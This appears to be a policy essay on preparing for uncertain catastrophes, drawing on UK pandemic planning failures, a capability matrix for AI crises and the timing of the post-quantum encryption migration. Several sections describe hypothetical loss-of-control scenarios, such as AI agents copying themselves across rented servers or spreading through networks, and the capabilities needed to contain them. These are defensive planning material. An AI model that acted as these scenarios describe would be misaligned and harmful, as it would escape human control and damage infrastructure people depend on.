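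From 2005 until the eve of COVID-19, official UK risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It gave 750,000 deaths as the "reasonable worst case". Multiplying the two figures gives 22,500 deaths a year, which overstates the average toll because it treats every pandemic as a worst case. But even if the average pandemic were only a tenth as deadly, the expected toll would be 2,250 deaths a year, enough to justify a large programme.

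Officials tested the plans in October 2016 in Exercise Cygnus, which lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons. The organisers set it in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that might infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee.

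The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, care homes and mortuaries could not expand quickly enough. The health service planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but social care would itself need help to take them. The official report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

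This warning described a specific harm and listed remedies. The response began promptly, in February 2017, when a committee of ministers met and the prime minister, Theresa May, noted that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The ministers agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, and the committee never met again.

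A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over in March 2017. Its work plan left out all three matters that ministers had just agreed on. By August, Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil emergencies, was reporting that the health department had not committed enough staff and money to the programme. The original deadline of early 2018 passed, and ministers gave the board another year.

Then the government began to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, which it called Operation Yellowhammer. In January 2019 Hammond's secretariat paused everything except Yellowhammer and a few essential activities. The readiness board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and next met on 23 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete, including much of the planning for extra capacity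 in hospitals and social care. Officials had finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on excess deaths.

The board's existence may have made matters worse, because ministers who heard that it was dealing with the problem had little reason to ask how often it met. Hancock told the inquiry that he found the board reassuring because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

The other failure concerned a different disease. The risk assessments contained two infectious disease scenarios, one for pandemic influenza and one for a new disease of another kind, which the officials modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths and the other had 200.

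These two figures led to separate sets of plans. Officials assumed nobody could stop influenza from spreading, so they planned to treat the sick and bury the dead. They assumed basic contact tracing would stop any other new disease after about 2,000 cases, so they kept a small tracing system. Public Health England, the agency responsible, regarded a few hundred cases as large-scale. Nobody had planned for a new disease that tracing might contain but that could also infect millions. COVID-19 was such a disease, and the country had to build mass testing and tracing from nothing during the emergency.

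The government had chances to notice the gap. In October 2013 its chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to plan responses to emergencies but only patchily to prevent them. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014, and later said he had begun to sound "like a broken record". In 2016 the health department paused its study of quarantine in East Asia to save staff time. Successive risk assessments also stated that a national plan for SARS existed. Hallett asked for the plan, received only two internal documents from health agencies, and was not satisfied that there had ever been one.

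Several government witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett disagrees because two other coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had appeared since 2002, which in her view made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She now recommends that governments work through many pandemic scenarios. Hammond said in her defence that no government can plan for everything and that her secretariat had lacked the staff to do this.

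Meyer, De Franco and Otto's caution about hindsight applies to this part of the case. Experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. The scientific committee behind the SARS scenario had called a new disease probable but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. Somebody should have asked what would happen if the next coronavirus spread more easily. But nobody had specifically warned ministers of a coronavirus pandemic, and the argument for such a warning looks far stronger now than it did in 2015.

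The weaknesses that Cygnus exposed were clear at the time, not only in hindsight. The organisers recorded them, ministers accepted the risk, and officials agreed on the work but did not finish it. Better forecasting or a better-worded warning would not have changed that. The causes were those that George and Holl described, above all that more immediate business took priority.

Some of that pull was justified. A no-deal exit had a fixed date and might have been months away, while a pandemic had a 3 per cent chance of occurring in any given year. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer even helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. The inquiry also heard that the government understood its supply chains better and had larger stocks of critical medicines. But the readiness board was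 behind schedule before Yellowhammer took its staff, and Hallett concludes that it would have missed its deadline anyway. It could have held its meetings during 2019 with very little effort.

It is harder to judge how many lives and how much money better preparation would have saved. Official figures attribute more than 225,000 deaths in the United Kingdom to COVID-19 by June 2023, and national output fell by a quarter between February and April 2020. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary at the time of Cygnus, told the inquiry that Britain might even have avoided the first lockdown by learning from other countries, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Hallett writes that investing in a testing and tracing system beforehand would "plainly have been worthwhile". She gives neither its yearly cost nor the share of the losses it would have prevented, and a finance minister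 would have needed both numbers in 2017. With losses this large, though, the system could have been worth funding even if it prevented only a very small share of them. If a pandemic costs £300 billion and has a 3 per cent chance of occurring each year, a system that costs £90 million a year pays for itself by preventing 1 per cent of the damage.

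## Deciding which capabilities to build when the future cannot be predicted

The calculation for a testing and tracing system weighs one capability against one danger, and it requires the probability of that danger. A cabinet that has to prepare for AI, drones and engineered pathogens faces many dangers and has agreed probabilities for almost none of them. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. In capability-based planning, planners instead write down many different emergencies, work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, and build the capabilities that many of the emergencies require.

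### Ranking by likelihood and impact

A ranking is quick to read, and it forces departments to compare dangers they would otherwise consider separately. It works well for floods and heatwaves, which have long records. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a large recent attempt to rank AI risks, in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 categories of risk. The experts judged that on current trends 18 of the 24 had a more than 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, which the researchers defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm.

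A government cannot decide which capabilities to buy from a ranking of risks alone, especially one on which three quarters of the entries are urgent. The categories also overlap, so the researchers warned against combining the probabilities into one figure. Some of the highest-ranked entries, such as "competitive dynamics", are causes of trouble rather than emergencies that a response team could train for. When the experts gave estimates for a world in which people take reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number of risks above 10 per cent fell from 18 to five, so they evidently think that preparation would help a great deal.

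### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on how likely outcomes are, or on what all the outcomes might be. With AI, experts dispute the odds themselves, unlike in roulette, where nobody knows where the ball will land but everybody agrees on the odds. For example, officials may know that advanced AI can help with certain cyber tasks but still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks on their economy will become (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*).

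Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for such cases in the early 2000s. Analysts start with a proposed plan and test it against many possible futures, often thousands of them on a computer. They look for the futures in which the plan fails and for what those futures have in common. Then they change the plan, or add a cheap hedge, and test it again. They wait until near the end to ask the decision-makers whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about. A robust plan does acceptably well in most of the futures, though it may not be the best plan in any of them.

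American bank regulators used a related approach in 2009, when they tested whether the largest banks could survive a deeper recession than most forecasters expected. In another version, Dutch flood planners choose defences they can extend later and agree in advance which measurements will trigger an extension.

If a government knew that the next pandemic would be influenza, it would do better to spend its money on influenza vaccine than on laboratories that can identify any pathogen. Choosing robust capabilities makes sense only where such confidence is unjustified, as it was in the United Kingdom before COVID-19.

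### What the British risk assessment leaves out

The United Kingdom ranks the risks it faces in the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document with a public version called the National Risk Register. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that a lead department is responsible for each risk, writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it, and estimates its impact and likelihood. Expert panels then review the work.

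This procedure excludes some dangers before anybody has ranked them. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The Cabinet Office, however, describes the assessment period as the next two to five years.

Both limits are useful in practice. Departments have some evidence about the next two years and very little about the next 20, and without a floor the list would fill up with very unlikely disasters. But a two-year horizon is too short for new technology. A danger six years away would not enter the assessment for another four years, leaving only two years to build a laboratory that takes three.

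The floor can also exclude dangers that matter. An event that killed all of the country's roughly 69 million people, with a likelihood of exactly one in 100,000 a year, would cause an average of 690 deaths a year. For AI, though, the floor may be a smaller problem than the lack of an agreed likelihood. Some forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above the floor, but the method requires a likelihood for each risk, and experts' estimates differ too much to provide one.

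The UK government assigns a lead department to plan for each risk in its assessment, so a risk left out may have no department with a duty to plan for it. British officials class AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that gradually undermines the economy and security. A department can manage a chronic risk with regulation and research without ever asking who would act if an AI system caused a sudden emergency. By contrast, China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents as potential emergencies alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

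The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method so that departments consider several scenarios for a risk, and will make changes from 2027. The changes should make departments less likely to plan for the wrong version of a known risk, but will not by themselves add risks beyond the horizon.

### American and British lists of capabilities

Capability-based planning came out of American defence policy. During the Cold War, the Pentagon could design its forces around one enemy. In 2001 it decided to plan around how an adversary might fight, because it could no longer be sure who the adversary would be.

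The Department of Homeland Security then applied the idea to civil emergencies. Its officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, worked out what responders would have to do in each, and published the result in 2007 as the Target Capabilities List. Twelve of the scenarios were about terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this choice skewed the whole list towards terrorism, and that the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

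The United Kingdom has a National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well the government could respond to its own worst-case planning assumptions. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and included a team to challenge the findings. The Cabinet Office says it is now dealing with systemic weaknesses that the review found, but has not said publicly what they are.

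The American officials derived their list from scenarios, while the British officials test capabilities they already recognise. A British reviewer can therefore find that a capability is too weak, but is less likely to notice one that nobody has thought of. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a government may need to do things it has never done, such as cutting off a company's computing power within hours. Mengesha and colleagues think the British assessment is still the natural place to plan for sudden AI emergencies. No British body is currently responsible for working out which capabilities such emergencies would require across departments.

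### From AI crises to a matrix

Earlier work on AI emergencies used a few hand-picked scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), for example, examined the US federal government's readiness for three scenarios, including loss of control. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the University of Oxford, proposed a more systematic procedure.

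They begin with four classes of AI crisis: loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system; power concentration, in which AI gives a person or group power that others cannot check; biological emergencies involving AI; and cyber emergencies involving AI. They divide each class along three axes, each a question with two possible answers. For cyber emergencies, they ask whether anybody intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts alone or a human approves the decisive step. For loss of control, they again ask whether few or many actors have the capability, along with whether the harm is tangible and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves.

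Three such questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each. One cyber scenario might involve a wave of criminals releasing AI agents that break into hospital networks unaided. Another, fitting a different combination, might involve engineers at a single large company approving a faulty AI-written update that shuts down the power grid. An official who thinks of cyber risk as hacking would probably have left out the faulty update. Where several scenarios fit one combination, the researchers prefer the most severe. Four complete classes would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

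The researchers define a capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means that a government can cut off an AI system already in use, and "contain × compute" means that it can cut off the computer hardware on which AI runs. Each entry has to name an action and the thing acted on, which excludes vague entries such as "cyber resilience". The full list has 65 capabilities.

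A rater then applies three yes-or-no tests, called gates, to each capability in each scenario. A capability is *applicable* (A) if the scenario creates a need for it. If it is not applicable, the rater leaves the other two gates blank. A capability is *deployable* (D) if a competent government could improvise it in time without special preparation. It is *necessary* (N) if the response would fail without it because it has no realistic substitute.

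Two of the scales run from 1 to 3. *Effectiveness* (E) ranges from no noticeable difference (1) to a change in the course of the crisis (3). *Externalities* (X) measure the harm done by the government's own action, which ranges from an action that takes only money and effort (1) to one that does damage for years afterwards or hurts people who faced little of the danger (3). Each scenario also has a *severity* (S), which is 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence.

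Timing affects all of these ratings. Cutting off an AI agent, for example, may work on the first day but be useless on the tenth. The rater therefore divides the scenario into moments and finds the first one that meets three conditions: the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know that it should act, and the measure could reach its target. The rater judges effectiveness, necessity and externalities at that moment. The assumption of good faith fits poorly with crises of power concentration, in which the government itself may be misusing AI.

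### The decision rules

The completed matrix does not contain a single overall score. A government chooses a rule that reflects what it cares about, and then counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies the rule:

*score of a capability = scenarios in which it satisfies the rule ÷ all scenarios*

Mengesha and colleagues apply five rules.

| Rule | Condition | Capabilities it favours |
|---|---|---|
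| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Those that help without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Those that change the course of the crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Those that cost only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | Those with no substitute |
| Worst-case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Those with no substitute in a threat to human existence |

The deployable gate is separate from these conditions and identifies which capabilities a government must build in advance. A capability is a candidate for funding now if it scores well under the chosen rule and nobody could improvise it.

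An invented matrix with three capabilities and four scenarios shows how much the choice of rule can matter. *Coordination* means each kind of crisis has a lead agency with a tested list of contacts in companies and allied governments. *Cloud cut-off* is the legal power and technical means to switch off rented computing. The *laboratory* can identify an unknown pathogen.

| Scenario | Coordination | Cloud cut-off | Laboratory |
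|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent copies itself across rented servers (S = 3) | E 2, X 1 | E 3, X 3, necessary | Not applicable |
| Criminals' AI agents attack hospitals (S = 1) | E 2, X 1 | E 2, X 2 | Not applicable |
| Engineered virus spreads (S = 2) | E 2, X 1 | Not applicable | E 3, X 1, necessary |
| Faulty AI update stops bank payments (S = 1) | E 2, X 1 | E 1, X 2 | Not applicable |
| **No-regret score** | **4 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **1 of 4** |
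| **Worst-case score** | **0 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **0 of 4** |

Under the no-regret rule, coordination comes first because it helps a little in every scenario and harms nobody. Cloud cut-off fails this rule in the scenario where it would be most effective, because switching off rented servers would also shut down the hospitals and shops that use them. Under the worst-case rule, only cloud cut-off matters, because it is the one capability without a substitute in the only scenario that threatens human existence.

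A small change to a rule can also affect the results. If the government applied the worst-case rule to global catastrophes too (S ≥ 2), the laboratory would tie with cloud cut-off. The scores also exclude cost. If coordination costs $2 million a year and the laboratory $50 million, a finance minister will want to know that before looking at the matrix.

### Have the probabilities really gone?

Critics can object that this kind of planning only hides the probabilities in the choice of scenarios, and the invented matrix shows that they have a point. If the planners add two scenarios, a virus leak from a laboratory abroad and a toxin made by a religious sect, the pathogen laboratory is useful in both. Its no-regret score rises from 1 of 4 to 3 of 6, while the score for cloud cut-off falls from 1 of 4 to 1 of 6. The laboratory is now clearly ahead, although nobody has learned anything new about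 how likely an outbreak is.

The reason is plain if one writes the score in a more general form:

*score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ*

Here *r* is 1 if the capability satisfies the rule in a scenario and 0 if it does not, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Counting scenarios gives each the same weight, 1/*n*, which is numerically the same as treating them all as equally likely. On the American list, a capability useful against every terrorist attack and nothing else would have scored 12 of 15, or 80 per cent. One useful only in the pandemic, the earthquake and the hurricane would have scored 20 per cent.

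Mengesha and colleagues concede that when planners use no weights, the make-up of the library "becomes the implicit weighting", and that adding weights brings back the prediction problem they wanted to avoid. They respond that they declare their axes in advance, so anyone can see the bias and argue with it. That is an improvement on a list written in response to one attack. But a declared bias still affects the result, and because they choose the most severe scenario for each combination, the set tilts towards extreme events.

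A better defence is that some conclusions do not depend on the weights. In the invented matrix, coordination satisfies the no-regret rule in every scenario, so it scores 100 per cent whatever the weights are. The choice between cloud cut-off and the laboratory depends only on the relative weights of two scenarios. Under the no-regret rule, the laboratory scores higher if the engineered virus deserves more weight than the attack on hospitals. Planners therefore need to know only which of the two matters more, and experts can judge that much more easily than they can estimate a yearly probability for each.

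Planners therefore need probabilities again when two expensive capabilities compete for the same money, or when a minister asks whether either is worth its cost. They can use the earlier calculation to find the break-even probability. If every expert's estimate is above it, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If only some are above it, the minister has to choose which experts to rely on, even with a matrix. The matrix also omits any emergency that nobody included in the set, and no weighting scheme can correct for that part of deep uncertainty.

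### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They assigned the ratings themselves and describe the results as illustrative.

The most consistent result was that governments cannot improvise, since the raters judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities needed preparation in most cases. The researchers also measured the gap between the capabilities that each class of crisis required and those that a government could produce in time. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for power concentration, but only 38 per cent for biological emergencies and 36 per cent for cyber emergencies. These differences are plausible because health agencies and cyber security centres already exist, while hardly any government has an office that could contain an AI system.

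Getting the government's own institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries were the two leading capabilities under nearly every rule. If a full set of ratings confirmed this, a government could start on both before deciding how much it fears the worst case. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination is useful in almost every scenario but seldom stops a crisis by itself. Under that rule, institutional action fell to about one of 28 scenarios (4 per cent), while "contain × deployment" rose to about nine (32 per cent).

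The capabilities needed only for threats to human existence were all forms of containment, applied to hardware, models, systems in use and infrastructure. Preparing for the worst case may therefore require few additional capabilities, but using them may cause harm, as the invented cloud cut-off did.

The finding that matters most for a budget is that up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once in some loss-of-control scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only part of the set "may effectively hold nothing". By the same calculation as for the six links from signal to response, 12 capabilities that each worked nine times in ten would all work together only 28 per cent of the time.

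If this is right, the decision rules also have a problem, because they score capabilities one at a time. A government that bought the three highest-scoring capabilities could still be unable to handle a scenario that needs 12. For such scenarios, planners would have to cost the whole set and decide whether to buy it or spend the money elsewhere, perhaps on preventing the crisis. Few capabilities were indispensable in biological scenarios, so a government could improve its response to them one purchase at a time.

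There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. No state has had to contain an AI system that escaped control, so the raters were guessing about what would work. A strict rater could judge almost every capability indispensable, and each capability has at most two ratings, too few to show how far another team would agree. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, although the power to cut off computing is far more useful to a country with data centres on its soil. A complete matrix would need thousands of judgements, so the researchers have tried using AI models as raters to save experts' time. They say somebody must check the AI ratings against those of human experts before relying on them.

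Their first two recommendations are modest and cheap, and do not depend much on the numbers. A government should name a lead institution for each class of crisis, and check whether its contacts with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators would work in an emergency. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had to build such networks after the crisis had begun.

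### If-then commitments

The matrix shows what a government should have but not when to use it. If-then commitments deal with timing without requiring anyone to predict when a dangerous capability will appear. An organisation promises in advance to take a particular measure if a test shows a particular dangerous capability. For example, an AI developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it will not release the model until its safeguards reliably prevent this.

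Several leading AI developers have adopted such commitments voluntarily, but the commitments have weaknesses even as company policy. Developers set different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Competition also makes the commitments hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of these developers, revised its policy so that any slowdown would depend on its rivals taking verifiable measures.

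According to Mengesha and colleagues, the state's role in these arrangements is largely unspecified. Somebody has to verify that a developer has crossed a threshold, compel an unwilling developer to act, and contain a dangerous model that is already in use. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents raise the same difficulty, because a report is of little use if the office that receives it cannot trace the cause or limit the damage. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

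Governments can also make if-then commitments of their own, like the health ministry that agreed to request money for laboratories once an AI system had helped novices with a dangerous step. But a government has to be able to carry out its response when the tripwire is crossed. To cut off a data centre, for example, it needs the law, the staff and the technical means in place beforehand. A government can sensibly use a tripwire to trigger spending only if it sets the threshold low enough to leave time to build what the money is for.

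Disagreement about thresholds can also delay action. Two governments may both promise to act when a model reaches a threshold, then argue over whether it has. Governments can build capabilities that score well under every rule, such as a lead agency, without first agreeing on a threshold.

### What officials ask for in exercises

In October 2025 RAND published an outline for planning the response to a loss of control over AI, and argued that such planning should start before an incident. RAND exercises from the same year suggest what officials would want in the plans. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI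 agents were responsible and were spreading through networks around the world.

The participants found that their best responses to the two possible causes of the attack were incompatible. If China had launched it, they wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent had caused it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A capability to find out quickly who or what was behind the attack would have helped in both cases, because it would have let a government choose the right response.

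They also listed "no-regret" measures, which they would take whatever the cause. These included strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Their priorities for investment were rapid analysis of AI systems, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Many thought the country's existing capabilities would not be enough.

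Some of these needs recur in a very different crisis. Another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series covers seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China stirred up American anger about AI and job losses before attacking AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to work out in time who was responsible. The report recommends faster attribution, prepared playbooks and clearer lines of authority, much as the earlier one did.

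This gives some support to the pilot's finding that coordination is useful almost everywhere, but the support is limited because one organisation designed both sets of games for similar players. The players also had no budget limit, and they asked for a great deal, from backup systems for food and finance to a private channel to Beijing. An exercise of this kind is a good way to find capabilities for the rows of a matrix but a poor way to choose among them.

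### Reducing vulnerability

One scenario in the pilot, about a race to build advanced AI, had no indispensable capability. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that their list may lack capabilities this scenario needs, or that emergency response may not be the right way to address the problem. Some harms are easier to limit beforehand, by changing what an attack or accident can damage.

*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which the researchers Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé wrote with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, advises governments to rely less on predicting probabilities and impacts. It recommends that they reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to adapt as knowledge improves.

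A hospital illustrates all three aims. If its staff can work from paper records for three days, it is less vulnerable to any computer failure. If its network is separate from those of other hospitals, a fault in one does not spread to the rest. If it can change its software supplier within a month, it can respond when someone discovers a new weakness. These measures help whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent out of control. In the earlier formula, *p × s × L > C*, they reduce *L*, the loss that an event would cause, so they are useful whatever the value of *p*.

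Such measures still cost money, and a government cannot make every hospital, bank and power station independent of its computers. Vulnerability is also growing as organisations rely more on AI. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. The easiest measures to justify are those that are also useful in ordinary years. Paper records and backup power help in any storm that cuts off the electricity, so a finance minister can approve them without taking a view on AI.

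## Working out when investment must begin

A finance minister who agrees to pay for a capability still needs to know the latest date work can start. That date depends on the capability's lead time, which is how long it takes to build. A hospital can arrange paper records in a few weeks, so it can wait for a fairly clear sign of trouble. Replacing the encryption in a country's computers takes a decade or more, so that work has to start well before the clearest sign of danger, a machine that can already break the encryption.

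Governments and companies have begun replacing much of today's encryption because a large quantum computer could break it. The lead time is unusually well documented, and in the second half of 2026 officials had to reconsider both the danger and the remedy.

### What a quantum computer threatens

Two computers that have never been in contact can agree on a secret key over an open line by using public-key cryptography. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard to reverse. RSA relies on multiplying two large prime numbers, which a computer can do in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a practical amount of time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer recover them quickly. Nobody is known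 to have built a quantum computer large enough to run it on real keys.

Public-key cryptography has two uses. *Key establishment* gives both sides the secret key they use to scramble their messages. *Digital signatures* prove that a message or software update comes from its stated sender. The ciphers that scramble the messages are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, so most of the work concerns key establishment and signatures.

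Secrets are at risk before a quantum computer that can break today's encryption exists. A spy can copy an encrypted cable now and decrypt it years later, which is called "harvest now, decrypt later". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this. New encryption installed in 2035 will not protect a cable copied in 2026. Signatures are less urgent because nobody can forge one until the quantum computer is running. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives this as the reason engineers have replaced key establishment first.

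### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the timing problem into a short formula. There is exposure if

*x + y > z*

where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the migration to new encryption takes, and *z* is the number of years until a machine can break the old encryption.

Suppose a foreign ministry has to keep its cables secret for 10 years, its migration takes 8 years, and the threat is 15 years away. The last vulnerable cable, sent in year 8, should stay secret until year 18, but an adversary who copied it can read it from year 15, so the ministry has 3 years of exposure. Cables sent in the first 5 years are safe because they no longer need to be secret by year 15. To protect all its cables, the ministry would have had to start migrating 3 years ago.

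If the threat is only 10 years away, the exposure rises to 8 years, and every cable the ministry sends before it finishes the migration is at risk. The ministry still finishes two years before the machine arrives, so an official who compared only those two dates would think the project was on time.

| Data must stay secret for | Migration takes | Threat arrives in | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 years | 15 years | 3 years |
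| 10 years | 8 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| 1 year | 8 years | 10 years | None, with 1 year to spare |
| 10 years | 1 year | 10 years | 1 year |

In an interview with AIwire (2024), an official of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US federal encryption standards, mentioned estimates of 10 to 15 years for *z* but said that nobody knew for certain. The foreign ministry only needs to know whether experts can rule out such a machine for the next 18 years, and on those estimates they cannot. The uncertainty matters more for an organisation whose data must stay secret for only a year.

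The formula doesn't show whether the migration is worth its cost. To judge that, a finance minister would still need an estimate of the harm from exposed data. The formula assumes that somebody has copied the data and that a secret stays equally valuable until the end of the period it must be protected, although a nine-year-old diplomatic cable may no longer embarrass anyone.

For most other capabilities, an attacker has nothing to store, so *x* is zero and the condition is *y > z*, as it was for the health ministry's laboratories.

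### From Shor's algorithm to the American deadlines

Researchers have known since the 1990s that a quantum computer would threaten modern encryption, but they were unsure anybody would ever build one, as Daniel Gardham of the University of Surrey recalls in WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. NIST opened its competition for replacement algorithms in 2016, 22 years after Shor's algorithm showed how a quantum computer could break existing encryption. Cryptographers submitted designs and tried to break one another's. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, so manufacturers waited eight years for a final design.

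Two of the three, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. These lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes them fast to use but may help an attacker. The third, SLH-DSA, is a signature method with a different mathematical basis. According to *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization* (Smith, 2026), NIST opened a separate call for more signature designs in 2022 because it did not want to depend so heavily on structured lattices.

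After a standard is published, manufacturers have to build it into products, and organisations have to buy those products and fit them into their existing systems. In the past this has taken 10 to 20 years, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. For a standard published in August 2024, that means finishing between 2034 and 2044. The US federal target of 2035, which a presidential memorandum set in 2022, is therefore near the early end of that range.

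In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting earlier deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems. These systems must have quantum-resistant key establishment by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant digital signatures by the end of 2031, six to seven years after the standards came out. The 2035 target still applies to other systems, although some news reports described the order as moving the whole federal deadline to 2030.

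Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) write in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that NIST will "deprecate" the old methods after 2030 and "disallow" them after 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that an organisation may still use a deprecated method if it accepts the risk, but may not use a disallowed one for the specified purpose.

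Even the 2030 date may be late for long-lived secrets. If an agency finishes on the last day of 2030 and its data must stay secret for ten years, that data is exposed to any machine that arrives before the end of 2040. The estimates from the 2024 interview put the arrival between 2034 and 2039, which would mean roughly one and a half to six and a half years of exposure.

The White House estimated in July 2024 that the federal migration would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $700 million a year. The figure leaves out national security systems, which handle classified and military information. It also predates the 2026 order, and agencies that must move faster may replace equipment before it wears out.

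### How far the migration has got

On the public internet, the migration is well advanced. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in December 2026 that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported that it protected 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network (Coin Insider, *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*). Most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and many users received it in an automatic update without noticing.

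These percentages are a poor guide to how much work remains because they measure traffic, so a popular shopping site counts for far more than an embassy's archive. They are also little help in judging progress on signatures, because Ryan finds that few systems use the new ones yet. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*, some had not fully identified their vulnerable systems. An agency needs to know where its encryption is to estimate *y* and tell whether it is late.

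### The discoveries of July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST had advanced to the third round of its new competition in May. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) credits the discovery to the company's researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), the work took the model about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialise in lattices.

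The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice that made the key much easier to recover. For HAWK-256, a small version used as a practice target, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A 96-core server could then recover a key in under four hours. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, still far out of reach. No working system depended on HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September.

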